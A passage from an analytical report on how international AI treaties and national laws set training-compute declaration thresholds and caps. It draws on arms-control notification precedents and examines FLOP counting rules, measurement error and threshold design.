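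- From 9,000 troops, a state must notify the others at least 42 days in advance.
- From 13,000, it must also invite them to send observers.
- Above 40,000, it may hold only one exercise in three years.

Separate thresholds apply to tanks, artillery and some other forces. The 40,000-troop threshold is the closest to a cap, although it only limits how often states may hold very large exercises.

Notice of military exercises is meant to give early warning, because an army preparing a surprise attack can pass off its movements as training. According to the OSCE, notification began in 1975 with a threshold of 25,000 troops, and observers were optional. Later agreements lowered the threshold. *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution, then before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, to lower the thresholds again to suit modern warfare.

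Russia and Belarus hold a joint exercise called Zapad ("West") about every four years. For Zapad-2017 they declared about 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for observation, while Germany's defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, expected more than 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Downsizes Zapad-2025 to Reduce Escalation Risks* (2025) puts the Belarusian part of previous exercises at about 13,000 troops. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Hold First Zapad Military Drills Since Ukraine Invasion* (2025) puts Zapad-2021 as a whole at roughly 200,000.

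Some of these large gaps may result from false reporting, but they can also result from different ways of counting. The Vienna Document counts troops under a single operational command, so a government can present activities in different places as separate exercises, while a rival will tend to count everyone who is moving at the time. The figures can't show how far Russia and Belarus shrank the exercises to fit under the limit, split them up, or misreported them. Only shrinking them is clearly legal. A treaty body that found many training runs just below a threshold would have the same difficulty interpreting them.

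In early 2022, Russian troops moved into Belarus for an exercise called Union Resolve. According to *Vienna Document*, an encyclopedia article, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally asked Belarus on 10 February for the numbers of troops and weapons. Russia's ambassador to Belarus replied on television that the forces were below the notification limit. Arms Control Today's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* puts the number of Russian troops in Belarus at nearly 30,000, more than three times the limit, and says the exercises masked preparations to invade Ukraine. The invasion began on 24 February. The Baltic states had no quick way to check the answer to the request they had made under the Vienna Document.

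### What happened in 2025

The next Zapad was due in September 2025. The original plan was for more than 13,000 troops in Belarus. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* notes that this would have obliged Belarus to invite observers. Valery Revenko, a Belarusian defence official, at first warned that Poland, Latvia and Estonia would not be invited because they had failed to host Belarusian observers at their own exercises. He later told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that planners had revised the exercise in April, cutting troops and equipment by nearly half and moving the activities further from the border.

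That left about 7,000 to 8,000 troops in Belarus, probably below the notification threshold as well. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) confirms that the cut removed the duty to invite Western observers. Belarus still invited all the Vienna Document states, including Ukraine. In *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, Bushuev (2025), Russia's delegate in Vienna, reported that diplomats and officers from 23 countries attended, including the United States, and complained that most NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation.

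This time the outside estimate for Belarus matched the reduced plan. OSW's *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025) reports that Lithuanian intelligence expected 8,000 troops in Belarus, 2,000 of them Russian, and 30,000 in the whole exercise. Most of the troops would therefore have been in Russia, where Belarus's openness didn't apply. The EU called on both countries to comply fully with the notification rules. Bushuev answered that Russia had taken countermeasures because Western states had stopped keeping their own commitments.

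The voluntary invitations suggest that Belarus didn't object to observers in principle, though it may have wanted to choose the terms. Chatham House describes the government as taking, "or at least claiming to take", steps to reduce escalation. An invitation that a government can withdraw is much less useful to a worried neighbour than a right to observe, particularly at a time as tense as 2022.

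Western governments have faced a similar accusation. Bushuev claimed that Poland reported about 8,000 troops to the OSCE for its Iron Defender exercise that September, while a Polish deputy defence minister spoke publicly of about 30,000. Arms Control Today also gives more than 30,000. The 8,000 figure comes only from Russia, and Poland may have been counting a smaller part of the exercise. But 8,000 is below the notification threshold and 30,000 is well above the threshold for inviting observers, so Poland's duties would again depend on what it chose to count.

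Before 2025, the Zapad figures were just below the threshold for observers and well above the one for notification. Russia and Belarus were apparently willing to file a notice but less willing to be required to admit foreign officers. If so, states stay just below the threshold that would burden them most, as companies do when reporting a merger would mean a long wait. Under a compute treaty that set its inspection threshold above its declaration threshold, the largest cluster of runs should then form just below the inspection threshold, where the treaty body would at least know about them. In Scher and colleagues' draft the two thresholds are the same, so the cluster would form among runs that nobody has to declare.

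## Compute reporting lines in draft treaties and existing law

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a numerical compute cap. These four are the draft by Scher and colleagues; Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025); *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the non-profit ControlAI; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues.

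| Draft | Lower line (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | Width | Duty between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 | Declare and wait for approval |
| The same, further training of older models | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10 | Declare and wait for approval |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 | Report and register |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 | Obtain a licence |
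| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | – | – |

The factor of 100 in the three main bands is probably a by-product of picking two round numbers. Scher and colleagues, for instance, give separate reasons for each of their lines.

Aguirre asks developers only to report and register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe this lower line as a licensing regime. The requirement for approval before training depends on capability, and applies to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre's band is therefore the closest of the three to a pure duty to declare.

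*A Narrow Path* requires developers to get permission for large training runs. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, asks for a licence requirement for training above 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have to present a plan for managing the risks to get a licence. The submission would ban certain capabilities, including superintelligence, but contains no compute cap. The 10^27 figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of the full *Narrow Path* plan.

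The table's entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. They write that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, and that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may well reflect what the team meant.

### Caps above and below the largest models

The caps differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because the drafters disagree about whether to stop AI development near its present level or to push it back. Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was larger than any previous training run. Such a cap lets developers keep all their existing models but forbids the next large increase in training compute.

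A number chosen this way goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated that the largest known runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in 2024 it found that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If that growth continued, the largest run passed 10^27 FLOP during 2026, and Aguirre's cap would now ban training at a scale that somebody has already reached. Aguirre allows for raising or lowering the cap.

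An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in *A Narrow Path* two years later. The paper describes 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. It argues that AI systems already matched people on many tests, that several experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute than the cap. It also proposes a lower "danger threshold", without giving a number. To train a model between that threshold and the cap, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Only a new international research organisation could train above the cap.

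A high cap makes slow reporting more tolerable. Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and later move to figures that the hardware certifies cryptographically. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, quarterly reports would come too late, because 100,000 H100s can cross it in seven hours. The same cluster would need almost ten months to reach 10^27, enough time for three reports. But a cluster with the power of a million H100s would reach it in 29 days, so even this cap would require advance notice for the largest clusters.

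Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* also limit computing speed. Aguirre's essay would require reporting from 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 1,000 H100s, and ban running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. These limits address a risk that a training cap misses, since a developer can get more out of a finished model by running it faster or in more copies.

### How Scher and colleagues chose their numbers

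The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Its companion piece compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. MIRI therefore proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train some strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted a safety margin.

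Part of the margin allows for better algorithms. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after the time of writing. It cites a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for training. At that rate, a run at the cap would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods. The cap would therefore allow models about as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and clearly better ones after two. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. If so, the margin would be gone before the treaty began.

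The lower line is set at 10^22 FLOP for more practical reasons. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Inspectors would check that runs above the line use only techniques on an approved list, to stop developers from benefiting from banned research. MIRI concedes that the lower line is a second gamble, because if someone secretly finds a far better algorithm, a run below 10^22 FLOP might be enough to do harm, and nobody would have to declare it.

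#### The separate cap for older models

Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. The draft treaty lets people keep using these models but limits further training (post-training) to 10^23 FLOP. For a model originally trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that limit is 2.5% of the original training compute.

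The cap for modifying an old model is only 10 times the declaration threshold, so the range between the two is much narrower than for training a new model. That seems reasonable, because an old model may already be near a dangerous level and a small addition could matter more.

The post-training cap is drafted less carefully. According to the commentary, this cap of 10^23 FLOP is meant for models from before the agreement, but the treaty text defines post-training as any training run after a model's initial training, whatever the model's age. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then refines it with another 2 × 10^23. The total is below the main cap, and the commentary suggests that this is legal, but the text, read literally, bans the second step because it exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators would need to fix this, because developers routinely refine models after initial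 training.

#### The limit on unmonitored chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The rule also covers groups with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s, and treats chips as one group if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Ordinary internet connections are slower than that, so two hobbyists cooperating from home would not create an illegal cluster by accident.

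Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A higher limit on unmonitored clusters would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 anyway so that an unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the cap. They would consider lowering the limit to eight, although MIRI admits that even a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

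The limit would also look too strict if danger began near the largest existing models and algorithms stopped improving, because 16 H100s would need roughly 2,000 years to match the largest known training run of 2025. The draft does not rely on either assumption.

A cluster within the size limit can still carry out a training run above the declaration threshold. Under the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s could reach 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap, in a year. The owner must declare such a run, but the chips can legally be kept outside monitored facilities. Compliance by owners of small clusters therefore depends largely on their honesty.

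### Approval and the meaning of silence

The draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before each run in the band. It also lets the treaty body order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities during training.

Another version of the text, *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but lets a run go ahead if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend the deadline any number of times, though a state can appeal against excessive delays. In the version with two inspectors, inaction blocks a run, so either government could stall a rival's project without giving a reason. Under the 30-day rule, the treaty body must at least extend the deadline to delay a run.

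A thirty-day review would still delay a developer by 9 to 23 days if, as Erben and colleagues estimate, a company knows the size of a run only one to three weeks before the main training starts. The treaty body in *Article IV* keeps declarations confidential unless it finds a violation, while in the full draft it shares them with the United States and China. Sharing would help a rival check a disputed run, but it would also give the rival a list of everyone else's projects.

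Approval is a heavy requirement for the smallest runs in the band. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs around a million dollars. Cost rises roughly in line with compute, so a run at the declaration threshold would cost about $10,000. Having two inspectors on site could easily cost more than the training. The draft does let the treaty body create exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These activities would get a presumption of approval inside the band and, in some cases, permission to exceed the cap.

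If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty body can change the thresholds immediately for 30 days. The change lasts longer only if the United States and China both agree to keep it. This is useful if a new algorithm makes smaller runs dangerous. But a run that was legal when it started could exceed a newly lowered cap before it finished, and a treaty should specify what happens then.

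### Objections to a cap below models already in use

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial uses of AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also cite cases in which governments accepted limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. The parties to those treaties knew fairly well what the weapons could do, but nobody knows how much training compute would make an AI model dangerous, which weakens the comparison with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

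The proposed cap is also far below the thresholds in current law. When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP and California applies its law from 10^26, 10 and 100 times the proposed cap. Politicians may ask why a treaty should ban training that their own regulators consider unremarkable. The same reader thought that political feasibility had shaped the legal thresholds more than any analysis of safety. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the legal thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, not when training becomes too dangerous to allow.

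Enforcement is a harder problem. Another reader argued that negotiators should plan around what they can enforce. As an extreme example, the reader described a superintelligence that needs only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, which no treaty could police.

Secret training runs are already hard to detect at 10^24 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units that look like those on ordinary commercial buildings. At 40% utilisation, that container would reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in secret would take eight years with 10,000 H100s, which is about the smallest facility that satellites reliably detect. Inspectors could therefore enforce the caps proposed by Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* with much more confidence than a reporting line at 10^24 FLOP.

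MIRI accepts that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but gives this little weight. Its position makes sense if dangerous models might need only 10^25 FLOP, because even a perfectly enforced cap of 10^27 would then permit them. If danger begins well above 10^27, MIRI's lower cap adds a large enforcement burden and blocks useful models for little gain. The choice depends mostly on how likely one thinks each case is, and there is little evidence on this.

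### Laws that require reports but set no cap

Existing laws use training compute to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer attention (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), but they don't limit how much compute a training run may use.

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. In the notice, the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the condition.

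A company that learns the size of a run only a week before training could legally send its notice a week after training began. By then, 100,000 H100s would have performed about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the 10^25 threshold. A notice that late would be of little use under a ban. The delay matters less under the AI Act, because crossing the threshold is legal and the Commission's main powers concern the European market. The Commission doesn't approve training runs, but it can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn from sale.

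The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer must then, in most cases, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, but does not have to notify anyone. The two European figures are also a factor of 100 apart. But both apply to legal activity, as do the two lines for most chemical plants, so the ratio is a poor guide to the width of a declaration band.

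The European Commission can change the compute threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend this arrangement as a model because algorithms improve quickly.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to announce a training run in advance, so a state might first learn about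 a very large model when the company releases it or reports a safety incident.

The United States briefly had a federal rule closer to a declaration threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because the government worried that a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. That would have given the government far more warning than the EU's two weeks, though companies may not have known the exact size of a run so early. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

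## Deciding what counts toward the total

These laws and drafts all measure training in FLOP, but they differ on which computation counts toward the total. Besides the main run, developers use computation to generate training data, run experiments that fail and refine the finished model. Two people who agree on everything the chips did can still disagree about whether a run exceeds a cap, because they include different parts of this work.

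Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. But 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic data, written by another AI model with 70 billion parameters. That model generated 4 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the better 2 trillion. Generating text needs only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this step took 2 × 70 billion × 4 trillion, or 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If generating the data counts, the total is 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 28% over the cap.

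The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the higher total, as long as the synthetic data isn't public. Erben and colleagues' proposed rules give the lower one. The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty don't mention synthetic data. Read literally, they also give the lower total, because writing text doesn't change any model's parameters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that counting FLOP still requires more precise rules.

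### Three sets of rules

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's state at that moment. Scher and colleagues count the operations in a training run, and they define a training run broadly enough to include self-play and large searches for good training settings.

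| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse it | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Large searches that update parameters are training runs |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
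| Merged models | Training of all the parts counts | Depends on how the developer combines them | Not mentioned |
| Later refinement | Counts | Counts | A separate run with its own cap |
| Number formats | All operations equal | All operations equal | Raw total or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

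### Synthetic data and failed experiments

The main reason to count synthetic data is that developers could otherwise move computation from the training run into the data. The developer in the example could generate ten times as much text and keep only the best twentieth, and the official total would stay at 7.2 × 10^23. The EU's AI Act also includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for their proposal.

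There are practical reasons for leaving the compute used to generate synthetic text out of the total. A developer can store synthetic text, sell it or train other models on it, just like text that people wrote. Inspectors can't easily tell from a dataset which parts are synthetic or which model produced them. The compute used per token also depends on how much generated text the model's owner discarded, which a buyer may not know. One widely used dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, and many of their developers have not disclosed the compute. A rule that counts only in-house generation would favour companies that buy their data.

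These objections make sense for a law that picks out models for closer attention. But under a ban, developers would have a much stronger incentive to exploit the exclusion, so the Commission's broader rule looks like the better starting point. A treaty could deal with bought data by requiring the seller to pass on a FLOP figure with it.

The Commission's exceptions would need tightening, though. Public synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore publish the 2 trillion tokens and cut its total from 1.28 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, but a failed experiment in data generation doesn't count if the developer discards the results. The developer could therefore also claim that the 2 trillion tokens it threw away came from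 a failed experiment, which would remove 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to exactly 10^24. That total is legal because the cap only bans runs above it.

The rules agree more closely when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. If the 20-billion-parameter model had written the 4 trillion tokens itself during training, generating them would add 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 8.8 × 10^23 under both their rule and the Commission's.

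Scher and colleagues' draft treaty may be the strictest on failed experiments. The Commission excludes them when they improve the model only through what the researchers learned, and Erben and colleagues compare them to insights from earlier research. Suppose the developer made 40 trial runs of 8 × 10^21 FLOP each to find good settings. Each trial is below the draft's 10^22 declaration threshold, but together they come to 3.2 × 10^23, and the draft treats a large search of this kind as a training run. It doesn't specify whether the search and the main run also count as one run. If they do, the total is 1.04 × 10^24, which exceeds the cap.

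### Distillation, merging and later training

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the teacher's training toward the student's total. That would leave a large gap in a treaty that lets people keep using older models, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. A student trained with less than 10^24 FLOP could acquire abilities from a teacher trained with several times as much.

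Erben and colleagues do count the teacher's forward passes when it supplies soft labels, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote no text and instead supplied soft labels for all 6 trillion tokens, that would add 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 1.56 × 10^24, so their rule isn't always the more lenient one. But it is hard to see why soft labels should count when text doesn't. A teacher that no longer changes gives the same labels for the same text whichever student is learning, so a developer could store and reuse the labels just as it could the text. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the questions that need more work.

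Developers can also build a new model out of existing ones. The Commission counts the computation that went into all the combined parameters. When a developer averages several models that share a starting point, Erben and colleagues count the shared training once and add the separate training of each model. When a developer joins several models into a larger one that uses only some of its parts at a time, they count only the largest part. Ten models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, joined this way, would count as 9 × 10^23 FLOP under their method, while the Commission would count 9 × 10^24, nine times the cap. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could hide compute this way, but saw no evidence that this would become common. A compute cap would give developers a new reason to try it.

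Post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it, supervised fine-tuning, took about 1% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, post-training took about 20%. Post-training counts toward the total when the original developer does it, but someone else may continue the training later. The Commission expects a company that modifies a model to take on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

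A third of the 20-billion-parameter model's original training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Two companies could each add 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in turn without passing that threshold, bringing the model's total to 1.18 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third test is a sensible way to decide who has legal duties, but it can't enforce a cap. A treaty needs either a running total for the model across all its owners or a separate limit on later training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only Scher and colleagues' draft sets such a limit in FLOP.

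### Number formats

Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the number of operations per second. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues count every operation equally, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues argue that the format makes little difference because, with the same number of FLOP, a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one.

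Scher and colleagues use the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They don't define the equivalent. If it depends on the number of bits, as their measure of chip performance does, a 32-bit operation counts double, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one. The 7.2 × 10^23 run would then count as 1.44 × 10^24 if the developer used 32-bit numbers throughout, though few developers would, because it is slow. The rule's more important effect is that developers can't reduce their total by counting low-precision operations as less than one.

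For BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest that such a discount could lower the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. A run of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP would then count as only 1.9 × 10^22. A treaty should not adopt this figure, because they derive it from energy savings rather than the number of operations, which doesn't fit their own rule that all operations count equally.

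### The Commission's 30% margin

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the total is an estimate. The Commission lets developers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The margin is allowed partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends.

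| Synthetic data | Reported total | Range within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 to 9.4 × 10^23 |
| Included | 1.28 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^23 to 1.66 × 10^24 |

Without the synthetic data, the run is legal even at the top of the range. Including the data raises the total by 78%, which probably puts the run over the cap, though the true figure could still be 10% below it. The counting rule therefore matters more than the margin here. A run with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.43 × 10^24 could be on either side of the cap.

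The 30% margin would also work differently under a ban, because a developer whose run really took 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP could report 9.7 × 10^23, which is within the margin and below a 10^24 cap. Deliberately choosing a low figure would violate the best-judgement requirement, but this would be hard to prove. A treaty could instead reward accurate measurement by requiring the top of the developer's error range to be below the cap. A developer with a 30% error could then plan for at most 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one that measured to within 5% could plan for up to 9.5 × 10^23.

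Erben and colleagues propose another allowance, which suits a reporting law better than it suits a ban. Developers could leave out minor activities that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They reason that compute thresholds are usually a factor of 10 apart, so 20% hardly matters. It would matter near a cap, where a run of 1.2 × 10^24 could be declared as 9.7 × 10^23.

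### Why utilisation dominates hardware estimates

Utilisation is the hardest input of the hardware formula to estimate. It usually ranges from 20% to 60%, a factor of three, and any error in it causes the same percentage error in the total. It depends on how long chips wait for data from memory and on how many calculations have to wait for the results of others.

Utilisation also changes during a project, which can affect the total. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, used the Commission's hardware formula to put the larger model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% utilisation would have given. The chips reached 85% of peak in a stage with long texts and 56% in a later reinforcement learning stage. These percentages came from training the smaller model, so they are estimates too, and 85% is far above the usual range.

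The developers also calculated that the chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations at 100% utilisation, so no argument about utilisation could put that run above 10^24. This check is useful for small runs, but it would not settle the imagined dispute, because those 1,000 chips could have performed 2.14 × 10^24 operations at full speed.

The design formula does not depend on utilisation, but it has errors of its own. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the formula's factor of 6. For the disputed model with 20 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, that range gives a total of 7.1 × 10^23 to 1.14 × 10^24 operations. Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work, but an estimate from hardware logs may include it because the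 chips do perform it. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the number of operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the design formula gives 7.2 × 10^23, a hardware estimate 1.4 times as high is 1.01 × 10^24, just over the cap. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures and combine them. They recommend the geometric mean (here 8.5 × 10^23) in the main text of their study, but the harmonic mean (8.4 × 10^23) in an annex. The choice hardly matters in this case, but a treaty should specify one. The treaty body should also keep the two original figures, because a large gap between them may indicate undercounting.

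### One rule for both lines, or two

The simplest approach is to use the same counting rule for the declaration threshold and the cap. A declared total then shows directly how close a run is to the cap, and developers need only one set of calculations. But any dispute about synthetic data or merged models can then arise at both the threshold and the cap, and a developer can avoid declaring a run by interpreting the rule narrowly.

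EU law already counts training compute differently at two thresholds. At 10^23 FLOP, where a model starts to count as general-purpose, the Commission includes only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, because it wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. At 10^25 FLOP, it uses a broader, cumulative count that includes the computation used to generate synthetic data.

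Copying the narrow count into a treaty would be a mistake, because it leaves out the compute used to generate training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with half a billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer selects those tokens from 6 trillion that a 70-billion-parameter model generated using 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The cumulative count includes both amounts, which puts the project at 85% of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Under the narrow count, the project is below 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would have to declare it.

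A better way to simplify the lower line is to count all the chip time a developer spent on a model, including data generation and failed experiments, and multiply it by the chips' peak speed. Nobody would have to estimate utilisation or decide which activities to exclude. Inspectors could also check this total more easily, because hardware records show how much work the chips did much more reliably than what each operation was for. The declaration could list the main activities separately, so the treaty body could still work out the narrower total for the cap.

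The drawback of a broad count is that more small projects would have to file. In the worked example, the broad count at 40% utilisation would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4.4 times the figure from 6 × P × D. For similar projects, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would therefore apply from about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP as counted by 6 × P × D, or roughly $2,000 of training at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's prices. That is acceptable if a declaration is a short form, but not if each project has to wait for inspectors to approve it. Developers could also disguise data generation as ordinary service to customers, which a rule for training projects would leave out. Even so, a broad count seems the better choice for the declaration threshold if developers only have to declare. If they also need approval, a drafter would do better to use the cap's own counting rule for both the threshold and the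 cap.

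## Choosing how far below the cap the line sits

In three of the draft agreements, the width (the cap divided by the declaration threshold) is 100, probably because the drafters picked round numbers. A drafter could instead work out the width in four steps: allow for honest error, allow for split runs, check how much warning the threshold would give, and count the runs that would have to be declared. Suppose again that the cap is 10^24 FLOP.

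### Step 1: honest error

A developer that estimates its run at just under the declaration threshold files nothing. The threshold should be low enough that honest mistakes can't carry such a run over the cap. Three things could make the true total larger than the estimate. The factors here are only illustrative:

- The estimate may be too low by a factor of 1.3, in line with the European Commission's 30% margin.
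- The developer may have left out computation that the treaty counts. In the earlier example, adding the synthetic data raised the total by a factor of 1.78.
- The run may last longer than planned. If a 20-day run lasts 25 days, it uses 1.25 times as much computation.

In the worst case, all three happen together and the factors multiply to about 2.9 (1.3 × 1.78 × 1.25). A run that the developer estimated at 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP could then end up just below the cap, so the declaration threshold should be no higher than that estimate.

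If the errors are independent, they will rarely all reach their extremes in the same run. The usual way to combine independent, additive errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. These errors multiply, so the calculation applies that method to their logarithms.

| Source of error | Factor | Natural logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.069 |
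| Counting rules | 1.78 | 0.577 | 0.332 |
| Overrun | 1.25 | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Sum | | 1.062 | 0.451 |

The square root of 0.451 is 0.672, which converts back from a logarithm to a factor of about 2.0. (The plain sum, 1.062, gives the worst case of 2.9 again.) If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve and one run in twenty exceeds each separate factor, about one in twenty will also exceed the combined factor. With a factor of 2.0, the threshold could be as high as 5 × 10^23.

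The worst case is the safer choice because counting errors aren't random. A developer that would rather not file will read the rules narrowly every time, and may pick a low estimate as well. The table also shows that a drafter can gain most from clear counting rules, which would remove the factor of 1.78 and leave a worst case of 1.6. Perfect measurement would remove only the factor of 1.3 and leave 2.2.

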